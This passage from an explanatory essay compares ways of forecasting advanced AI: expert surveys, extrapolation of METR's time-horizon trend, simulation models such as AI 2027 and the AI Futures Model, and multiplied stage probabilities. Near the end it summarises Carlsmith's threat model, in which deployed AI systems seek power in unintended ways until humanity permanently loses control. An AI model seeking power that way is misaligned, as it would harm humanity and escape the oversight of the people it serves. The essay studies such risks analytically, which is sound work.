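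Newer surveys have questions that would suit Cooke's method better. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes 80% of the time. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed, the evaluation organisation METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

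A set of such questions would have the problem Calleo describes, because the answers all depend on the pace of AI progress. In a year of unexpectedly rapid progress, people who always expect rapid progress would do well on nearly every question, and Cooke's method would give them most of the weight. More questions of the same kind would not show whether they had real insight or had been right once about a single trend. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can be equivalent to more than about 15 independent questions.

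A good score on independent questions would show that an expert can judge what AI will do in the next year or two, but the same expert might still be poor at judging how long the last obstacles to HLMI will take to overcome, or whether a war will interrupt research. Analysts could choose questions with longer horizons, but then they would have to wait longer to calculate the weights.

### What a pooled distribution represents

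Averaging experts' probabilities gives the forecast of someone who picks an expert at random and believes whatever that expert thinks. Its variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within individuals + variance between individuals' means

Suppose one forecaster expects HLMI around 2040 and another around 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance within individuals is 100 and the variance between them is also 100, so the pooled distribution has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 years. The pooled standard deviation would be the same if both forecasters agreed on 2050 and each had a standard deviation of about 14 years.

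Murphy and colleagues made this calculation for LEAP's experts. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, their uncertainty about their own answers accounted for 49% of the variation, and disagreement between them for 51%. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The typical expert's own middle range was 9% to 28%, and the middle half of the experts' best guesses ran from 9% to 30%. The middle half of the pooled distribution was wider than either, from 7.3% to 34.6%. The spread of best guesses alone leaves out each expert's uncertainty about their own answer.

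A combined distribution can be wide because the experts disagree, because each expert is unsure, or both. If they disagree, finding out which assumptions divide them may help. If they are all unsure, asking more experts will not make the answer much clearer, and a planner may have to wait for new evidence or prepare for several outcomes.

With enough respondents, the margin of error on the average opinion can be very small even if the pooled distribution covers a century. The pooled distribution reflects only the doubts and disagreements that people express, so a mistake that all the experts share doesn't widen it. The true uncertainty about HLMI may therefore be greater than the spread of even a very wide pooled distribution.

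## Extrapolating measured trends

An alternative to asking experts is to measure how fast something has improved and assume it will keep improving in the same way. The forecaster chooses a measure, a type of curve and a period of past data, then fits the curve to the data and extends it into the future with a band showing the likely error.

Extrapolation uses a measure's own past as the sample, and for AI that past is only a few years long. The sample is also self-selected, because people seldom extrapolate a measure that has barely changed. They mostly choose trends that have been steep and steady so far, and some of those will have been steady by luck.

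### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock with variance s². The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost one year, the next year's change starts from the higher level. Fitting a straight line instead assumes that costs return to the line.

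The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends it h years ahead. The forecast can miss for two reasons:

- New shocks accumulate. The sum of h independent shocks has variance h × s².
- The estimated drift is wrong, because it includes the average of m past shocks, which has variance s²/m. The forecaster repeats this mistake every year, so after h years it is h times as large and its variance is h² × s²/m.

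Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

error variance = s²(h + h²/m)

With six past changes (m = 6) and a forecast ten years ahead (h = 10), the variance is s²(10 + 100/6), or 26.7s², and the standard deviation is 5.2s. For solar panels, s is about 0.15, so the 95% range would run from about a fifth of the forecast price to four and a half times that price. If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the variance would be only 10s². Error in the estimated drift adds more variance than new shocks do whenever the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back (h > m). Having to estimate s² as well raises the expected squared error, relative to the estimated s², by another two-thirds when m = 6.

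Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They repeatedly picked a past year and forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks are not independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Adding one parameter for this dependence made the formula match the errors at almost every horizon, although Farmer and Lafond chose the parameter's value to produce that match. In the example above, the parameter raises the variance from 26.7s² to about 46s².

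The test excluded 13 of the original 66 technologies because they showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which trends would last, so the test may make extrapolation look safer than it was.

Choosing a different explanation for the trend improves forecasts only a little. Under Wright's law, costs fall with cumulative production rather than with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on Wright's law were only slightly more accurate than those based on time, and that the two methods usually missed in the same direction.

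### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI is the growth of METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) mainly uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

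Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person a second or so and the longest 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and a computer scored the results. For each system, the researchers fitted a logistic curve:

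chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 1/2. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which (t/H)^β equals 1/4. If β is 0.86, that is a fifth of H, and in practice 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that AI will succeed 80% of the time at tasks it can now do half the time once the time horizon has doubled twice.

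Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of H against release date for 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025. The horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. They estimated the margin of error with a bootstrap, repeating the analysis on 10,000 random redraws of the groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts. In 95% of these repeats, the doubling time fell between 166 and 240 days.

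| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The figures for GPT-4, o1 and Opus 4.6 come from METR, as quoted in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The 2026 measurements use a revised set of tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

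Recent growth has been faster than the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days using only models from 2024. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR later corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The article gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. The chart showed seven, but four is a fair summary of the recent estimates.

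### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single set of tasks stops being a useful measure once AI systems can do nearly all of them, and Sarma and colleagues noted that this often takes less than two years. The research group Epoch AI addresses this problem by combining many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model assigns each AI system an ability score and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce the results. Two systems that were never given the same test can still be compared through other systems that were given both tests. Points on the index have no natural meaning, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

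Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which METR used in a study of the company published in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's help with research caused most of the acceleration.

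The result depends on which models are in the series. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which left out the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could still argue that the Mythos model was a single jump and the rate was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

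The measured acceleration also depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. One company's index can therefore rise faster even if the world's best AI systems are not improving any faster.

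### From three hours to a month

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a 50% horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. They chose a month because new employees often start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with this horizon might be able to learn a job's context as a person does. They estimated that AI would reach this horizon around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

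The same calculation for the 80% horizon starts from the 3.1 hours METR measured for the Mythos preview in May 2026. Reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167 / 3.1), or 5.75 doublings.

| Doubling time | Months needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days (top of Kwa and colleagues' interval) | 45 | February 2030 |
| 7 months | 40 | September 2029 |
| 166 days (bottom of the interval) | 31 | December 2028 |
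| 4 months | 23 | April 2028 |
| 89 days | 17 | October 2027 |

The 95% interval for the long-run trend is 14 months wide. Switching to the recent trend moves the forecast date by 17 months, well outside that interval.

If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. LEAP's panelists expected this to take longer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an even chance that it would happen by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Most panelists probably answered before the Mythos result came out, but even from the earlier record of 1.5 hours, the seven-month trend reaches eight hours in 2027.

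Kwa and colleagues' interval is narrow partly because the bootstrap accounts only for the choice of tasks and for chance in each attempt. It assumes that the trend will not change, yet they attribute most of their uncertainty to such changes and to the difference between their tasks and real work. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of how much uncertainty the bootstrap omits. Suppose the yearly growth of the horizon varies with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the forecaster has six yearly changes. Three years ahead, the error variance is 0.25 × (3 + 9/6), which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 doublings. With a doubling time of seven months, the 95% range is about 15 months either way, twice as wide as the interval in the table. Half a doubling may also be too low, since the fastest-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data tended to have the largest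 shocks.

### Which curve, and from when?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, reports that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because there is no sign of levelling off yet.

If growth in the horizon were going to level off at a ceiling, current measurements would not show it. Where an exponential curve gives a horizon of E, a logistic curve with ceiling L gives E / (1 + E/L). At 3.1 hours, a ceiling of 1,000 hours lowers the horizon by 0.3% and a ceiling of 100 hours lowers it by 3%, and both differences are too small to detect. Yet the higher ceiling would delay AI's reaching 167 hours by only about two months, while the lower one would prevent AI from ever reaching it.

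Growth could also be faster than exponential. If the next doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches a time horizon of 167 hours in 32 months instead of 40. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months, so the horizon would become infinite in early 2032. An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite economy, because an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have no finite horizon. Kwa and colleagues think that training AI for long tasks and using it to automate AI research could speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it. Modellers who simulate AI progress often start from the time horizon and include such effects.

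Task length may also be an uneven scale for measuring difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed much of the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and 2024, so growth in those years may predict later growth less well than it seems to.

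A longer window gives a forecaster more data, but some of it may describe conditions that no longer hold. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, errors kept falling as the window grew to 16 years, which favours using all the available data when a trend is stable. For AI, the case for a short window is that methods changed around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. But Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on only seven leading models.

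A short window also relies on the least certain measurements. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people take to do them. Opus 4.6 could do so many of these tasks that the 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. It came out about ten months after o3, so a horizon of 12 hours implies a doubling every 3.7 months between the two models, while 5.3 hours implies 6.5 months and 66 hours implies 1.9 months. The 5.3-hour figure is close to the old trend, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real. METR now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on the set of tasks it used until November. It also has not tested every major model, so the series has gaps.

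Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of these human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic timing error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings and would shift the date AI reaches 167 hours by about eight months. The check could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the doubling time too.

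### A month of whose work?

METR's testers were skilled but new to each project. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI systems' success was in line with the contractors' times. A task that takes a maintainer a month could therefore take a contractor 5 to 18 months. If the target is a month of a maintainer's work, AI needs another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings in task length, which adds 16 to 29 months at seven months each.

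Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, which rarely comes with automatic scoring and often involves other people. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones, which suggests that the measured level of ability is misleading and the trend less so. But even the messier tasks could be scored by a computer. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked AI systems to design new evaluations for its November update, and its staff found none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote the update, *AI R&D-relevant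 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap in level is very large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. The horizons inferred from the capabilities index were 33 times longer for OpenAI's agents and 41 times longer for Google's. Going from 16 minutes to a month of work would take 9.3 doublings. At seven months each, that would take 65 months, until early 2032.

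Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. But OpenAI's figures for lower success rates show rapid growth. In March its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. So the length of task they could do at a given success rate in that range more than doubled in seven months. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and if they choose harder ones as the agents improve, the figures understate progress.

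None of these horizons can be converted into a date for HLMI, which covers every task, including physical ones. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference takes 3.3 doublings to close, or 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months. To extrapolate to HLMI, a forecaster has to decide which kind of work will be automated last, and there may be no measured trend for that work.

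## Simulating many possible futures from uncertain inputs

An extrapolated trend leaves out anything that might change the trend, such as a shortage of computing power or AI that speeds up its own development. To include such effects, a forecaster has to build a model of how they work, and the model will have inputs that nobody knows exactly. Monte Carlo simulation converts doubt about the inputs into doubt about the date. It has five steps:

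1. Write equations that turn the inputs into a date.
2. Give each uncertain input a probability distribution, and specify which inputs tend to be high or low together.
3. Draw a value for each input at random.
4. Calculate the date from those values. This is one run.
5. Repeat thousands of times. The share of runs in which the event has happened by a given year is the model's probability for that year.

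Here is an invented model. Suppose AI reaches HLMI once somebody trains a system with enough arithmetic operations. The modeller writes the number needed as a power of ten and draws the exponent from a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of the runs need between 10^27 and 10^33 operations. The largest training run so far has used 10^27. Each year the exponent of the largest run grows by 0.25, 0.5 or 1, with equal chances, and it keeps the same rate throughout a run. Then

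years until HLMI = (exponent needed − 27) / yearly growth

A run that draws 32 and 0.5 gives (32 − 27) / 0.5, or ten years. The distributions are simple enough that we can calculate exactly what a very large number of runs would show.

| HLMI arrives | All runs | After discarding impossible runs |
|---|---|---|
| Already | 16% | 0% |
| Within 1 year | 21% | 6% |
| Within 5 years | 49% | 39% |
| Within 10 years | 72% | 67% |
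| Within 20 years | 91% | 90% |

The results have a long tail. The median is 5.2 years, but 10% of runs take more than 19 years and 1% take more than 35. These long runs mostly combine a high requirement with slow growth, and dividing by a small growth rate makes the wait longer.

In 16% of the runs, the exponent needed is below 27, one standard deviation under the mean, so HLMI should already exist. It does not, so the modeller discards these runs, which is an application of Bayes' rule. Each remaining run then counts 1 / 0.84, or 1.19, times as much as before, so that the total is still 100%. The average exponent needed rises from 30 to about 30.9, and the median wait rises from 5.2 to 6.5 years. The near-term forecast changes most. The chance of HLMI within a year falls from 21% to 6%, while the chance within twenty years barely changes.

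Discarding all of these runs may go too far, though, because enough computing power for HLMI may already exist without anyone having worked out how to use it. A modeller who believes this should add a delay to the equations and keep some of the runs.

### Brains as a measure of the computing power needed

In 2014, Anders Sandberg simulated when whole brain emulation might arrive, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Emulation needs scanners, computing power and an understanding of how neurons work, so it can arrive only once all three are ready. Assuming emulation is possible, Sandberg's median date was 2059, and half of his runs fell between 2047 and 2074.

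Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) used the brain only as a guide to how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. She based her distribution for this amount on six comparisons, or anchors.

| Anchor | Computation it is based on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain does from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
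| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all these estimates are too low. The anchors are far apart. If a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in its first 30 years, whereas the figure for evolution is about 10^41. Cotra then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much the largest developer would spend. Transformative AI becomes possible in a run when the developer can afford the computation it needs. Her median date was about 2050.

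The projections went out of date faster than the anchors. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, it had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement by a factor of 16, and halving every eight months by a factor of about 33,000. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Systems trained with well over 10^24 operations have not transformed society, which is evidence against the lowest version of the lifetime anchor.

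Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added a feedback loop in which AI takes over some of the tasks in AI research and chip design, so software and hardware improve faster. Developers can then train more capable AI, which takes over more of the tasks. The date of full automation depends most on how much computation AGI needs, and how suddenly it comes depends most on how much more computation it takes to automate all tasks than to automate 20% of them.

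Davidson's inputs gave AGI in about 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and newer data bring the median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The equations stayed the same, so the difference of about ten years came from the inputs.

### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, came with a simulation of when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. Such an AI can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Project, the small organisation that wrote the scenario, built two versions of the model. The simpler one started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks and extended it to the length that a superhuman coder would need. Of the two forecasters who supplied the inputs,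 Nikola Jurkovic put the necessary horizon at 1.5 months and Eli Lifland put it at ten years.

The model gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, the total approaches 10 × D, so if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows that the other inputs then matter little. The table excludes the model's adjustment for AI speeding up research.

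| Growth needed | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| From 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| From 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 234 | 45 |

The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 80, but on the accelerating curve they give dates only about eight months apart.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed this out in June 2025. When somebody reran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. They fitted almost equally well, but one gives an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Running the model backwards also implied that AI had sped up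 research since 2022 by far more than the forecasters believed.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some of this criticism. A bug caused most of the trouble with the backward run, and fixing it would have delayed the median by nine months. With Lifland's inputs, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the team's own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

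The team responded to the criticism that the model is insensitive to the starting horizon by saying that nobody should change that input alone. If doublings get easier as AI improves, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon is at a much earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer. This answers the nanosecond example, but it requires the modeller to know where on the curve today's AI is.

The team also defended the accelerating curve by arguing that exponential growth never reaches an infinite horizon in finite time. If an AI that beats people at tasks of every length ever exists, growth must therefore have been faster than exponential at some point. The argument is sound for horizons measured in human working time, but we can't infer from it when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay close to exponential until AI can do tasks that take months. Lifland's intuition was that the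 acceleration becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, later than the model's formula implies, but he found no equally simple formula that was better.

titotal concluded that nobody should base important decisions on such a model and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agreed about the plans, but argued that people who refuse to model the date still rely on an implicit guess about it. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting that lawyers will still have work in ten years.

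### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* simulation with the AI Futures Model. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Researchers, AI systems and computing power for experiments all contribute to better software. Better software raises effective compute, which makes the AI systems more useful for research. The model dates several milestones in turn:

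- Automated Coder: an AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding
- Superhuman AI Researcher: an AI that makes the company's human researchers unnecessary as well
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks

With Lifland's median inputs, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old one, with the accelerating curve, had forecast January 2027. Changes to the equations accounted for about three of the five years' difference. They included diminishing returns to software research, a smaller boost from early AI systems and a limit on computing power for experiments. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

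In the model, the team first estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute and guessing how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that this input alone can move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

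Some of these inputs are guesses, and forecasters can revise them quickly when impressive new systems appear. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the necessary horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

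Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of dating the Automated Coder. The first uses the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the rest grows exponentially:

months = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

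Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2, the speed-up needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which runs from August 2026 to May 2028. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the coding.

The present speed-up is the weakest input. METR's study of software developers found a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, but people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. With the other two inputs unchanged, a present speed-up of 1.1 gives a date of October 2029, and a speed-up of 4 gives September 2027.

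The other new method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. The forecasters relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each 15-point gain has come with a tenfold rise in revenue. They also guess how much revenue a company would have when it first has an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, as well as on how capable its AI is.

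Each forecaster weights the three methods, giving the most weight to the coding speed-up, and the model averages the resulting probability distributions. The forecasters then adjust the result for what the model omits.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of Automated Coder | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
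| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier because events had moved at about 75% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. He also became slightly more confident because the three methods gave him similar dates. Lifland moved his later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and reduced them to 60% and 80%. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government or company deliberately slows it, so the chance of an Automated Coder by any of these dates is lower if such a slowdown is possible.

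### A result the model had almost ruled out

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. METR's November study found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

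The team responded by keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate, as in the invented model above. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because rising from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most runs that reach 1.7. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

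Filtering is correct if the model has the right form and only its inputs were in doubt. But a result with a chance below 4% is also evidence that the form is wrong. Suppose someone had been 80% sure of the model, and thought a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. After seeing the speed-up, they should be only 44% sure of the model:

0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.44

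Filtering also leaves fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs, and these come from the extremes of the input distributions, where the forecasters had probably thought least about the numbers. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. METR's estimate is also very uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to how the model gets from AI research to everything else. The model treats the move from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as more of the same research. People who expect slower progress usually dispute this, because AI may need data from other fields that nobody can collect quickly. METR measured only progress in AI research, so its results cannot settle the question. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of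 a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Inputs that move together

In many simulations, the computer draws each input separately, which assumes that knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Suppose brain emulation needs a scanner and a computer, and each has a 30% chance of being ready by 2050. If they are independent, the chance that both are ready is 9%. If the same research budget or economic boom drives both, the chance could be as high as 30%. When inputs are added together, ignoring a positive correlation makes the range of results too narrow, because high values of one input offset low values of another too often.

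The AI Futures Model includes some correlations. For example, in runs where AI improves quickly at coding, it also tends to improve quickly at choosing research directions. In December 2025, 17% of all runs with Lifland's inputs had a self-improvement loop at least as strong as the one in the *AI 2027* model. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35%. Multiplying the chance of a superhuman coder in 2027 by 17% would therefore underestimate the chance of both by about half.

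It isn't always clear whether a correlation is positive or negative. Kokotajlo suspected that a late Automated Coder could lead to a faster takeoff, because companies would have far more computing power by then. A modeller has to specify dozens of such relationships, usually without data.

### Multiplying many stages

Some forecasters do without simulation. They list the stages that an outcome requires, give each a probability and multiply. This is valid if each probability is conditional on all the earlier stages:

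P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In August 2015, Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of passing each stage gave him about a 2% chance of the nomination, which he went on to win. The calculation treats the stages as independent, but a candidate who survives the first three has shown that the original doubts were mistaken. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of passing each. Before the race, his overall chance of passing any given stage is still 50%. But his chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6, or about 11%, seven times the result for independent stages.

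The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that, by 2070:

- people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically in the world (65%)
- they have strong incentives to do so (80%)
- systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but are still attractive to use (40%)
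- some of the systems that people use seek power in ways that cause great damage (65%)
- this grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%)
- the loss is an existential catastrophe (95%)

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Critics doubted that people can do this conditioning properly. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people fail to imagine how different the world would be if the early stages had happened, and hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%. That hesitation lowers the result substantially, since six stages at 97% each multiply to 83%, while six at 90% multiply to 53%. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, raised a similar worry and thought the true risk was far higher. A list of required stages also leaves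 out other routes to the same outcome, so the product can be too low even if every probability is right.

The same method can make early dates look nearly impossible. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten conditional probabilities and got a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. The lowest of the ten was 16%, for running AGI at less than $25 an hour. Kokotajlo objected that their median estimate of the computation needed was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. When a product is this small, its lowest factor is worth checking first, because raising it from 16% to 80% would multiply the result by five.

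### The chance that the model is wrong

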